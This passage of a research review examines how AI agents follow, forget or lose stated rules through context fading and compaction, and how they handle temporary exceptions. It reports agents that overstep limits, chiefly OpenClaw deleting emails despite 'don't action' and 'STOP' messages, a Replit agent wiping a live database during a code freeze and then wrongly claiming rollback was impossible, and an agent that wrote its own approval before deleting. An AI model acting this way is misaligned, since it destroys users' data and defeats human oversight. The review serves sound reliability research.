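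Not every low score on this benchmark shows a habit overriding an instruction. One of its eight categories consists of faulty questions, such as a multiple-choice problem whose options are all wrong. The model is supposed to notice the fault without being told to do anything unusual. The benchmark also doesn't measure what each model would have done without the instruction.

Newer benchmarks address the second problem. *ReFormBench* (2026) uses each model's unrestricted answer to find the formatting habits that need correcting. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) uses only questions that a model answers correctly under normal instructions, then counts how often the model still gives the standard answer when told to deviate.

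Huang and colleagues ran coding tasks with a rule withheld to see what agents did by default, and used human labels where these runs were inconclusive. They then gave 12 models tasks with 25 to 35 rules each. The models followed 72.1% to 85.9% of all the rules that could be scored, and 66.1% to 78.6% of those that went against the default behavior. The two rates differed by an average of 5.8 percentage points.

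That 5.8-point difference understates the effect of habit, because rules that opposed the default made up about 52% of the verdicts and so lowered the overall score too. The models scored about 12 points lower on these rules than on the remaining ones (5.8 / 0.48). A language model took part in 87% of the verdicts, and a different judge agreed with it only 62% of the time on a small sample. But among the verdicts that came entirely from software, the difference from the overall score was even larger, at 13.1 points. Habit seems to make rules harder to follow, although the models still obeyed most of the rules that opposed it.

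Prohibitions were not especially hard for these models, which failed 20.8% of the rules that forbade something or set a maximum and 23.8% of those that required something or set a minimum. OpenVLA, by contrast, usually carried out the task it was told not to do.

### Whether stronger models close the gap

One reply is that better models will follow the rules they read. HANDBOOK.md is the best evidence for this. The best model met every requirement in 21.9% of trials in June 2026, and Claude Fable 5 reached 36.2% in July. The current leaderboard on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 52.3%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 47.7% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 47.1%.

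Under this scoring, one missed requirement fails the whole trial, and a task has 12.7 requirements on average. If a model met each one independently with probability *p*, it would pass about *p*^12.7 of its trials. The three best scores would then correspond to *p* of about 0.89, 0.92 and 0.95. Real failures are not independent, but the calculation shows how a model can meet nearly every requirement and still fail half its tasks. It also suggests that the chance of missing a given requirement fell by more than half in a few months.

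Some of this improvement may have little to do with obedience. About 72% of the requirements are results the agent has to produce, such as a correct spreadsheet, and the rest are things it must not do. A model that got better at spreadsheets would score higher even if it was just as likely to break a rule. ScopeBench separates ability from obedience, but its published results don't cover the newest models. Among the models they do cover, the more capable ones were not reliably more obedient.

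More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. Panavas and colleagues found that a higher reasoning setting raised Claude Opus 4.8's score by 3.0 points, left GPT-5.5's unchanged and lowered GLM 5.2's by 2.7 points.

Progress on other benchmarks looks slower. ByteDance Seed has since reported Inverse IFEval scores of 69.3 to 80.9 for nine models, so the best is only a few points above the 2025 result. On ComplexConstraints, a Surge AI benchmark in which rules depend on one another and some apply only under certain conditions, GPT-6 Astra leads with 70.8%.

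Stronger models are clearly getting better at work governed by long lists of rules, and a current model will probably follow a single, clearly stated rule that leaves it a way to finish. There is much less evidence that models follow rules that prevent them from finishing. Unfinished-Bench tested no proprietary models, but GLM 5.3's 1.0% shows that a model can follow such rules under pressure. The owner of a home robot would have to test this directly, by filling the counter and asking the robot to put the shopping away.

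## How long a stated rule lasts

The owner's stove rule has to hold for months, but most of the rules tested above had to hold for only one job. Over time, a rule in the prompt can fade, meaning that it stays in the context window but has less effect as more text follows it. The software that runs the agent can also delete the rule to make room. In the last section's notation, π(a | k, s, θ), fading happens when the text *s* grows until the rule *k* makes little difference. Deletion removes *k*, so the agent may return to its old behaviour even though nobody has withdrawn the rule.

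### Rules that stay in view and fade

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested whether compliance with stated rules fades during a session, using 4,416 simulated debugging sessions with 12 models. At the second turn, the agent read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three required it to begin each reply with "STATUS:", end it with an audit marker and include the incident number. The other five prohibited bullet points, headings, code blocks, the first person and the word "however". The agent kept investigating until turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, when the user asked for a detailed report on the incident. Software then checked the report against the rules by matching text strings.

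The table shows how often Mistral Large 3 followed five of the rules, in percent, with 30 reports at each depth.

| Turn | Incident number | "STATUS:" | No bullet points | No code blocks | No first person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 73 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 53 | 93 | 100 |
| 13 | 100 | 100 | 37 | 73 | 100 |
| 16 | 100 | 100 | 33 | 77 | 100 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 27 | 80 | 100 |
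| 25 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 53 | 97 |

The data support a narrower claim than Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions decay with depth while requirements persist. Only two of Mistral's five prohibitions clearly weakened, and compliance with the other three stayed at 87% or above. Mistral is one of four models, out of 12, with records for each rule, and the other three models show different patterns. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the rule against bullet points fell from 60% to 10%, but the model also left out the required audit marker in more than half of its reports at every depth. Nemotron 120B showed no steady trend. Gemma 4 31B used bullet points in 2 of 363 sessions and broke no other rule.

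An incident report is much more likely to prompt bullet points and code blocks than the word "however", so the strength of the habit may matter as much as whether the rule forbids or requires something.

Gamage suggests that the policy file gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the text grows. This is a hypothesis, since the commercial services did not expose the models' attention weights. Another possible explanation, which Gamage's design cannot distinguish from the first, is that the agent copies its own earlier replies. Each reply that begins with "STATUS:" is an example for the next one. A reply without bullet points gives the agent nothing to copy, but a single lapse leaves a bulleted list in view.

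To find out why models stop following a rule, Gamage ran the sessions in three versions. The first was the ordinary conversation. The second added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all. The third, tested only on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, instead added 20 descriptions of similar length about neutral monitoring tools. The content of the cloud descriptions accounted for 62% of the extra failures in Gemini and all of them in Llama. Length alone accounted for the remaining 38% in Gemini. But in a statistical analysis of 4,004 sessions, the number of tokens predicted failure, while the number of turns did not (p = 0.78).

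Sessions with the cloud descriptions also had more tokens, so the token count may partly be a proxy for the descriptions' content. Whether token count or content matters more, the number of turns is a poor predictor of how long a rule will last.

Gamage did not test whether "never reveal a password" fades as "never use bullet points" does. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) used a much wider range of rules, though these were also about form and style. They collected 1,446 rules that real users had given to chatbots, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and left out those that models tend to satisfy without being told. They then tested eleven models in simulated 50-turn conversations. When a single rule was given at the start, the models' average accuracy in following it fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12%.

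Accuracy fell by 38% when the user gave three rules at the start and by 63% when the user added them one at a time. The second figure overstates how much the rules' effect faded, because those conversations began with one rule to satisfy and ended with three. Some of the loss could also have occurred because the researchers deleted the oldest text whenever a conversation exceeded a model's context window.

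When the user replaced the old rule with a new one, accuracy returned to its first-turn level, then declined faster than before. This suggests that restating a rule would help for a while. Gamage recommends restating it at least every ten turns for Mistral and every seven for Qwen.

A model that has stopped following a rule can usually still repeat it. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, made two copies of each conversation. The user asked the next question in one copy and asked the model to repeat the rule in the other. In 88.6% of the cases where the model failed to apply the rule, it could still repeat it. An owner who asks the robot "do you remember what I said about the stove?" would therefore learn very little about whether it will follow the rule.

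Their results also show that stated rules do not always fade. Across seven models, the share of answers that met both the rule and the request was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Individual models averaged between 62.4% and 100%, and the weakest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost ten percentage points over those turns. Most of the failures were therefore already present at turn 3, but these 12-turn conversations were short compared with SEQUOR's 50 turns.

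### How a summary removes a rule

A long job eventually fills the context window. Agent software usually deals with this by compaction, which replaces the history with a summary. Write *H* for the history, ℓ(H) for its length in tokens and L for the most the model can read. When the history reaches a set fraction α of that limit, the software asks a model for a summary C(H) and continues from the summary alone:

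$$H \;\to\; C(H) \quad \text{when} \quad \ell(H) \ge \alpha L$$

In tests reported in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the summary of a 100,000-token history was on average 182 times shorter than the original. Summarizers are typically instructed to record the state of the work and the next steps. An agent can continue tidying an inbox without the sentence "ask me before you delete anything", so the summary may omit it.

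A well-known case of this kind happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence safety lab. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue described asking OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that acts on a user's computer, to suggest emails to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". OpenClaw began deleting emails without waiting. Yue sent "Do not do that" and then "STOP OPENCLAW" from a phone, but the agent carried on, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. It deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

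Yue said the same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the instruction. She was not certain that this was the whole cause. Before the incident, she had removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find from the agent's files, but she said she might have missed something. Compaction before the agent began deleting emails would also not explain why it continued after she told it to stop, since she sent those messages after the compaction.

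Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an inbox of 460 emails and OpenClaw's summarizing instructions. The software compacted the history once, at 100,000 tokens, and then sent a message such as "keep going" that did not authorize any deletion.

| Stage | Sessions with an unauthorized deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
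| After compaction, with the rule restated | 13 of 100 |

The rule was missing from the summary in 75 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%). When the summary kept the rule, the agent deleted emails in 2 of 25 sessions (8%). The sessions are not fully independent, because the researchers continued each of 20 runs with five different messages. But if the agent had been as likely to delete something before compaction as after it (30%), the chance of seeing no deletions in all 20 runs would have been less than one in a thousand (0.7²⁰).

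Restating the rule prevented only a little over half of the violations. In one session, the agent wrote a statement of approval itself and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time. A summary can also change the task. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a summary turned "suggest what you would delete" into deleting promotions and spam, so a restated rule would conflict with the summary.

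### How much of a rule survives

Wang and colleagues then built ConPACT, a larger test with 15 rules and three kinds of history: chats, agents using tools, and long research tasks. They put each rule in the user's first message, compacted the history, and had another model judge whether the rule was still in the summary. On average, 17% of the rules survived, but this average covers very different methods, including two that use no written summary and kept almost nothing. The table gives survival rates in percent for some of the others.

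| Model and instructions for the summary | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic's instructions | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's instructions | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's instructions | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's instructions | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's instructions | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

OpenClaw's instructions include a heading for constraints and preferences, which seems to help in the first two columns. GPT-5.4-mini summarized longer histories and had fewer trials, so its rows are not directly comparable with the rest. The chat column is probably too pessimistic, because each of those histories joins about 128 separate conversations, and a summarizer could easily treat an instruction from the first one as out of date.

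Wang and colleagues also tested 126 rules that people had written in real software requests, and none of the six methods they compared kept more than 28.6% of them. But losing a rule does harm only when the agent's old behaviour would break it. The agent still chose the permitted response at least 80% of the time, perhaps because it would often have done so without the rule.

Rules lasted better in shorter histories. With tool use, about 90% survived in histories of 10,000 tokens. Rules also lasted better when they came late. With gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's instructions, 36% survived when stated in the first message of a 100,000-token history, 57% when stated in the middle and 80% when stated at the end. Halving the history raised these to 59%, 70% and 81%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to distance from the request for a summary, which comes at the end of the history, so halving the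 history brings the earliest messages much closer to the request.

Wording helped less. With the same model and instructions, 24% of rules survived when stated plainly, 36% when preceded by "For the rest of this session", 38% when preceded by "This is an important constraint", and 37% with both phrases. Repeating a rule in more messages quickly raised its chance of surviving up to about ten repetitions, but added little after 30.

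ConPACT also lets us compare fading with deletion. The researchers gave gpt-oss-120b a request that it could handle in a permitted or a forbidden way, and varied what came before the request. In the first three rows of the table, the model chose between two answers. In the last row, it could act freely with its tools, on a subset of six rules. The figures are the percentage of permitted responses.

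| History | Full history, no rule | Full history, rule at the start | Summary of that history | Summary, with the rule added after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 46.1 | 65.1 | 58.5 | 98.3 |
| Research | 49.1 | 70.7 | 53.9 | 94.5 |
| Chat | 51.2 | 59.2 | 54.6 | 93.6 |
| Tool use, free action | 27.8 | 73.4 | 31.8 | 99.7 |

In the two-answer tests, the rule lost more than half of its possible effect while it was still in the history. When the agent could act freely, which is closer to real use, the full history preserved much more of the rule's effect, and compaction removed nearly all of that effect. In every row, a summary followed by the rule did better than the complete history with the rule at the start, so avoiding compaction would not have been enough to keep this model to its rules.

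### Which rules disappear

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, any rule could disappear. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) examined more consequential losses, testing seven models on nine tasks in which the natural way to carry out a request would break an earlier rule. Software checked the agent's final tool call for violations. Without any rule, the agents took the forbidden action in 47% of episodes. With the rule in view, they never did, so they had clearly adopted it. After one compaction, they took the forbidden action in 30% of episodes, and two of the models did so in 59%.

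Five of the rules were arbitrary company policies, such as a spending limit of $100 or a ban on emailing outsiders. Compaction raised violations of these by 50 percentage points. The other four forbade things that models often refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number, and violations of those rose by only 6 points. Training had built that reluctance into the models' weights, which summarizing the context does not change. The stove rule is like the company policies, because nothing in the robot's training supports it once the sentence stating it is gone.

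Chen checked that leaving the rule out of the summary caused the violations. The model GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when given the full history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule in 60% of trials when given a summary that omitted it, and the rate returned to zero when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

Chen also had three models write summaries for one another. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the acting model broke a company policy, with 15 trials in each cell.

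| Author of the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

Both the summarizer and the acting model affect how often agents break the rule, although Chen attributes the failure to the summarizer alone. GLM's summaries were clearly the safest for all three acting models, but with DeepSeek's summaries, violations ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model acted. An agent may guess that a company would not want its contracts sent to strangers, even after the rule is gone.

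When Chen cut the maximum summary length from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%. Repeated compaction raised violations from 0% to 78% over four rounds. A home robot that ran on one continuous conversation for six months would go through many more rounds.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured the effects of repeated compaction on stronger agents in jobs lasting hours. The agents had to rebuild an existing program from scratch under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no building on or wrapping the original. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth, even though the summary instructions explicitly asked for constraints that should persist.

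On average, GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries lacked 2.73 of the three rules, GPT-5.4's lacked 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6's lacked 0.51. The GPT models also compacted several times as often as Opus at the lowest threshold, so the later averages probably come mostly from them. This change in the mix of models probably explains part of the rise from 0.92 to 2.65. The rest occurs because each summary draws on the one before, so a missing rule stays missing unless somebody repeats it.

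Ordinary performance scores would not reveal the loss of the rules. Compacting more often made no measurable difference to task scores for the two models with context windows of about a million tokens. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can recover its progress by rereading its own files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. They did not show that losing the rules led to cheating, because in their runs the cheating began before the first compaction.

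They found a similar pattern in 44 real coding sessions. Of 269 constraints users had stated, 81% survived the next compaction. Compaction lost 6.2% of requirements about what to build, 35.9% of instructions about how to work, and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. These survival rates are far higher than the 28.6% in Wang and colleagues' coding histories, though different models wrote the summaries, and more than a third of the 269 constraints were descriptions of the product, which summaries tend to keep. Still, an owner can't rely on a "don't touch this" instruction lasting when over a third of them are lost in a single compaction.

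### Keeping a rule out of the summary

On ConPACT's chat histories, telling the summarizer to preserve every lasting rule raised rule survival from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3-30B, but most rules were still lost.

A better method is to store the rules separately. Some software never summarizes the system prompt, and in Chen's tests compaction caused no additional violations of rules placed there. When a rule arrived later, Chen's software kept its exact wording outside the history and reinserted it after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and returned violations to 0% in all seven models. Agents still completed 99% of similar but permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was simply in the conversation.

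This requires the software to identify which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues used a separate extractor, a small language model with 9 billion parameters that processes each user message as it arrives. It looks for instructions meant to last beyond the current request, rewrites each as a single sentence and adds it to a list. The software attaches the list to the end of every summary. The extractor caught 90.3% to 95.1% of the rules across the three kinds of history, and agents then chose the permitted response 93.4% to 96.3% of the time. Placing the list last should also counteract fading, at least right after a compaction.

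The score for rules caught doesn't show how often the extractor stores one-off requests as permanent rules, because those mistakes wouldn't lower it. The extractor also has no step for removing a rule from the list. If it had stored "put the bins out on Friday" during the holiday week, the software would give the robot that instruction again after every later compaction.

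## Temporary exceptions and the return to normal

Unlike the stove rule, the holiday instruction should have no effect after its week ends, so the robot has to tell a temporary change from a lasting one.

### Exceptions and other changes to a rule

Several kinds of change sound almost the same when the owner says them. Suppose the stove rule is in force.

| Kind | Example | What happens to the rule |
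|---|---|---|
| Exception | "You can put the soup pot on the stove tonight." | It still covers everything else, and covers the pot again tomorrow |
| Amendment | "From now on, pots are fine, but nothing else." | A new version replaces it for good |
| Suspension | "Ignore the stove rule until the builders leave." | It has no force for a while, then returns unchanged |
| Revocation | "Forget the stove rule." | It ends |
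| Violation | The robot puts the pot there without permission. | It stays in force, and the robot has broken it |

All five cases could look the same on camera, with a pot on the stove. They differ in what the owner said and in what the robot should do tomorrow. A policy that learned from the recording alone could not distinguish a one-night exception from the end of the rule.

Governments also make exceptions to their rules. In *Unrules*, Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters (2021) apply the title's term to decisions that lift or limit a regulatory obligation, such as waivers, exemptions and exceptions. They argue that these decisions can make the law more efficient, but that too much freedom to grant them can weaken a regulatory scheme. Similarly, if an owner gives the robot a new stove exception every evening, the stove rule will eventually have little or no effect.

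### Schauer's argument that an exception is part of the rule

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in "Exceptions" (1991) that there is no logical difference between an exception and the rule it qualifies. On this view, we need exceptions largely because the available words happen to cover more than the rule is meant to. The owner says "every Thursday, except in holiday weeks" because English has no common word for the evening before the bin truck comes. If the household called that evening "bin night", the rule would be "put the bins out on bin night", with no exception for holidays. Finkelstein (2000), in *When the Rule Swallows the Exception*, quotes Schauer's conclusion that anyone who adds an exception to a rule is "simply changing it".

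As a claim about what a rule demands, this is hard to fault. Write *w* for a week, *w*\* for the holiday week, and *f*(*w*) for the evening when the bins should go out. The rule before and after the owner speaks is

$$f_{\text{old}}(w) = \text{Thursday} \qquad\qquad f_{\text{new}}(w) = \begin{cases}\text{Friday} & \text{if } w = w^* \\ \text{Thursday} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The new rule has no expiry date, so a robot given it from the start would never have to change its behavior.

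But this robot already has the old rule, so it must update that rule to handle the exception, and it could easily get the update wrong. It might store "the bins go out on Friday" as a permanent rule, which would produce the right behavior throughout the holiday week. A trial that ended on Friday night would not reveal the mistake.

The robot may also have to undo the update later, depending on how it stores the exception. If it stores the new rule in full and knows which week it is, it has nothing to undo, because the formula already gives Thursday for every later week. If it can't keep track of dates, it has to overwrite Thursday with Friday and change it back afterwards, which requires a copy of the old rule and some signal that the exception is over. Schauer's argument doesn't cover these steps, because it compares what two rules require, not how an agent switches from one to the other.

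Finkelstein objects to the argument itself. Schauer considers cases where following a rule would defeat its purpose. The holiday is one, since the Thursday rule was meant to get the bins out before the truck came. But other exceptions arise because the rule conflicts with something else that matters. In Finkelstein's example, a sign limits entry to authorized personnel, and someone behind the door is having a heart attack. A doctor who goes in can still regard the sign as binding, and nobody needs to rewrite it. Finkelstein takes the idea of conflicting rules from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who treated the law against assault and the permission to defend oneself as two rules that interact.

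Whether an exception is part of the rule or separate from it also matters when the facts are uncertain, because two rules with the same scope can then lead to different behaviour. Finkelstein explains that if the absence of self-defence is part of the definition of a crime, the prosecution has to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. If self-defence is a separate defence, the state may require the defendant to prove it. A robot that isn't sure whether the owner gave permission to use the stove faces a similar problem. If it treats permission as a separate exception, it keeps the stove clear until it has evidence of permission. If its rule is "use the stove only on permitted evenings", the wording doesn't specify what to assume.

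Schauer was also wary of exceptions that a decision-maker adds while applying a rule. He thought a rule stops being a rule if new exceptions can be added in light of everything relevant, and he would depart from a rule's wording only when the result was absurd. Finkelstein replies that Schauer's account gives no basis for distinguishing new exceptions from accepted ones. The distinction is easier to make for a robot, because either the owner stated the exception beforehand or the robot came up with it. In Unfinished-Bench, the office test described earlier, agents that broke a rule most often cited the user's goal as their reason, which is the kind of improvised exception Schauer warned about.

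### Which instruction takes precedence

In ordinary deductive logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Defeasible reasoning uses rules that support their conclusions only until something defeats them. The bins then need two rules and a priority between them:

$$\begin{aligned} r_1 &: \text{Thursday} \Rightarrow \text{bins out} \\ r_2 &: \text{Thursday in a holiday week} \Rightarrow \text{bins in} \\ & \; r_2 > r_1 \end{aligned}$$

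On the holiday Thursday, the conditions of both rules hold, and the robot follows *r*₂ because it has priority. A week later, the condition of *r*₂ no longer holds, so the robot follows *r*₁ again. The exception never changed *r*₁, so nobody has to restore it.

Philosophers disagree about whether this fits the usual idea of a rule as a statement about every case. Hart held that a rule ending with "unless" is still a rule, even if nobody can list all the exceptions. Holton develops a logic for such rules in *The Exception Proves the Rule*, but *Exceptions and Supersession* argues that his account is also unsatisfactory. A list of known exceptions that the owner can extend is enough for a robot.

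Holton also cites a legal maxim that one can infer a rule from the exceptions people make to it. From "put them out on Friday this week", the robot could infer that some other day is right in other weeks, even if the owner leaves out "then go back to Thursdays".

Lawyers traditionally settle conflicts between rules with three principles: a more specific rule overrides a more general one, a newer rule overrides an older one, and a rule from a higher authority overrides one from a lower authority. The conflict between the holiday instruction and the Thursday routine is easy to settle because the instruction is more specific and newer, and it comes from the owner.

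The more specific instruction is not always the more recent one. Suppose the owner said in March that the kettle may stay on the stove, and in June said "never put anything on the stove". The robot would leave the kettle there if it followed the more specific instruction, but remove it if it followed the more recent one. The owner may have forgotten the kettle or may have meant to include it, and the robot can't work out which from a general principle, so it should ask.

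An agent must check a speaker's authority before it considers how specific or recent an instruction is. If a guest says "just leave that on the stove this once", the instruction is as specific and recent as possible. An agent that considered only those two features would let anyone override any rule with a narrow request. In the HANDBOOK.md test, the vice president whose email got an agent to dismiss an employee lacked the necessary authority.

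In *Symplex*, Deane and Ray (2025) built a learning agent, a simulated car, in which newer rules take precedence over older ones. In their system, SYMPLEX, a reinforcement learner works out the best behaviour under the current penalties. The system then looks for actions the learner would take that never appear in expert demonstrations, and treats them as probable violations. A program called ACUITY generalizes these into a readable logical rule, such as "driving off the road is invalid". The system penalizes every action the rule covers, with larger penalties for newer rules, and repeats the process.

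The car learned to stay on the road and not to enter a junction on red. Deane and Ray then added demonstrations on a larger map where a pothole blocked the way. An absolute rule against leaving the road would have left the car stuck. SYMPLEX learned a rule against entering the pothole, with a larger penalty than the one for leaving the road, so the car drove around the hole and back onto the road. If the penalties were, say, 10 for the pothole and 2 for each step off the road, a two-step detour would have a total penalty of 4 and be the better choice.

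The car is still penalized for leaving the road, so the old rule keeps its weight, but the new rule outweighs it. This is closer to Finkelstein's conflicting rules than to Schauer's rewritten rule. The penalty also favors a short detour.

Setting the size of a penalty by recency is risky, though, because a trivial new preference could outweigh an old safety rule. Deane and Ray demonstrate the method on this one scenario and report no success rates. They don't test whether the car would stay on the road once the pothole was filled. The car also learned its exception from new demonstrations and further training, so the experiment doesn't show that it could learn one from a sentence.

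### The holiday week, day by day

To follow the holiday instruction, the robot has to get four things right.

It has to know when the exception starts. If the owner speaks on Monday, nothing should change until Thursday.

The robot has to work out which chores the exception covers. The recycling probably moves to Friday as well, because the same truck collects it, but the laundry, which the robot also does on Thursdays, stays on Thursday.

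The robot has to know what a temporary exception overrides. If the exception moves a Thursday routine to Friday, only the day changes. If the owner has forbidden the robot to go outside after nine, that rule still applies on Friday.

The robot also has to know when the exception ends, which can depend on a date or an event. Suppose the garden gate is locked on Friday evening. If the exception ended at midnight, the bins would stay inside, but if it lasted until the job was done, the robot could try again early on Saturday before the truck came. The owner in this example adds "then go back to Thursdays", but many people would leave that out.

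Storing an exception's end condition with the instruction is one way to avoid relying on the model to end it. *Structured Authority Injection* (2026) proposes this for agents that plan with a language model. An operator's overrides become records that the software adds to every prompt. Some last until the operator cancels them or the job they concern is complete, others last until the end of the mission, and others apply a set number of times before the software removes them. The planning model can read the records but cannot create, change or delete them. The holiday instruction would be an override with a count of one.

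The next table shows which of the two chores the robot does each evening if it handles the exception correctly, and if it makes each of three errors. The truck normally comes on Friday morning, but in the holiday week it comes on Saturday.

| Evening | Correct | Ignores the exception | Spreads it to other tasks | Never reverts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday to Wednesday | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
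| Thursday, the holiday | Laundry | Bins and laundry | Neither | Laundry |
| Friday | Bins | Neither | Bins and laundry | Bins |
| Next Thursday | Bins and laundry | Bins and laundry | Bins and laundry | Laundry |
| Next Friday | Neither | Neither | Neither | Bins |

Under the five tests, ignoring the exception is a failure of adoption, spreading it is interference, and keeping it is a failure of reversion. Each robot makes eight decisions on the Thursdays and Fridays, one for each of two chores on four days. The three faulty robots each get six right, so a single accuracy score would not distinguish them.

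Over 52 weeks starting with the holiday, there are 208 such decisions. The robots that ignored or spread the exception still make only two mistakes, which is 99% accuracy. The robot that never reverts makes two mistakes in every later week, 102 in all, and its accuracy falls to 51%. It would have scored 100% in a trial that stopped after the holiday week. Over a long enough period, though, an agent can ignore every exception and still have a high average accuracy.

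The consequences also differ. A robot that ignores this exception leaves the bins outside for an extra day. A robot that never returns to the normal schedule puts them out on Friday evening, after the truck has gone, and misses every collection until somebody notices.

### A code freeze that an agent broke

Ignoring a temporary instruction can do far more damage than that. In July 2025, Fortune reported that an AI coding agent made by Replit had deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", a temporary ban on changes to working systems. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Jason Lemkin, a tech entrepreneur who was trying out the tool, described the incident on social media.

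A freeze suspends a coding agent's normal permission to make changes. While it lasts, the agent has to hold back from what it was built to do, so its trained habits all favour breaking the freeze. In later messages, the agent described running unauthorized commands and violating explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. It also said it had panicked in response to empty queries.

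Those messages are poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation without access to what made it act. The agent also wrote that the database could not be rolled back, but Lemkin then recovered the data manually. Its account doesn't show whether the agent overrode the freeze instruction or no longer had it in its context window.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had heard the "code freeze" complaint "loud and clear". Replit began automatically separating development and production databases and improved its rollback systems. It also began work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risking their code.

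The planning mode comes closest to what Lemkin had wanted. It would turn a temporary prohibition into a setting that a person could switch on and off, without relying on the model to track when the freeze began or determine when it was over. The separation of databases is permanent, so it keeps the agent away from live data even when no freeze is in force.

### Suspending some actions and resuming them later

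An agent may have to suspend part of a plan and carry on with the rest. *Learning When to Withdraw* (Abouzahra, 2026) tested this with small language models in a simulated purchasing office. Each prepared action depended on stated conditions, such as a supplier's certification or authority to spend. Events then removed some of these conditions and restored others. At every step, the model chose one of eight options for each action, including proceed, withdraw and resume, and software compared its choices with a fixed policy.

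Under the policy, new evidence that undermines an order only suspends it, and the agent should resume the order if a later event fixes the problem. If someone revokes the authority behind the order, fixing the evidence later does not restore it.

Abouzahra tested three models with general instruction training but none on this task, and four fine-tuned versions of the smallest. Abouzahra fine-tuned one version on an original set of 3,000 scenarios and the other three on an enriched set that added cases the original lacked, including actions with a backup condition. The table gives results on 100 scenarios of kinds not included in the training.

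| Model | Required withdrawals made (of 188) | Supported actions wrongly withdrawn (of 34) | Dependent permissions withdrawn (of 55) | Independent permissions kept (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, not trained on the task | 6 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Qwen 7B, not trained on the task | 11 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Llama 8B, not trained on the task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Qwen 3B, original training | 88 | 26 | 13 | 12 |
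| Qwen 3B, enriched training (three versions) | 125 to 161 | 0 or 1 | 26 to 41 | 6 to 9 |

Across all three test sets, the models without task training made at most 6% of the required withdrawals, and the fine-tuned models made 46% to 86%. Fine-tuning taught the models to stop actions, but some stopped them too often.

The second column of numbers shows this best. An order that needs either of two certificates should go ahead when only one of them fails. The model with the original training withdrew 26 of the 34 actions that another condition still supported, even though its prompt stated the rule and gave a worked example. Its training data contained no such cases, so withdrawing every action connected to a failed condition fitted the data as well as the correct policy did. The robot trained to pick up a mug at one table and a plate at another had the same problem. The models without task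 training made none of these errors, but only because they withdrew almost nothing.

The enriched training largely removed that error, but the last two columns show another. Some permissions in the simulation depend on another permission and should be withdrawn when it is, while others are independent. The enriched versions withdrew more of the dependent permissions than the original version did, but they also kept fewer of the independent ones. They may have become more likely to withdraw any permission without learning to tell the two kinds apart. Even the enriched version with the highest overall accuracy proposed at least one forbidden action in 30% to 53% of scenarios, depending on the test set.

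The results for resuming actions look much better. On the kinds of scenario used in training, the fine-tuned models correctly resumed 91% to 100% of the actions they had withdrawn and that a repair had made possible again. But the simulation announced each repair and showed the model its earlier decisions, so the model didn't have to notice the repair or remember what it had withdrawn. On the new kinds of scenario, no model had more than five chances to resume an action.

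Abouzahra trained each version only once, so the study cannot show how much results vary between training runs. The enriched set also differed from the original in several ways, and the models without task training ran at lower numerical precision. Two earlier models trained on scenarios of the original kind wrongly withdrew 15 and 16 of 34 supported actions, so the error seems to be real, although 26 may be an unusually high count.

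### Endings that nobody announces

People often don't say when an exception is over. An owner who says "use the back door while the hall floor is drying" expects the robot to work out for itself when the floor is dry.

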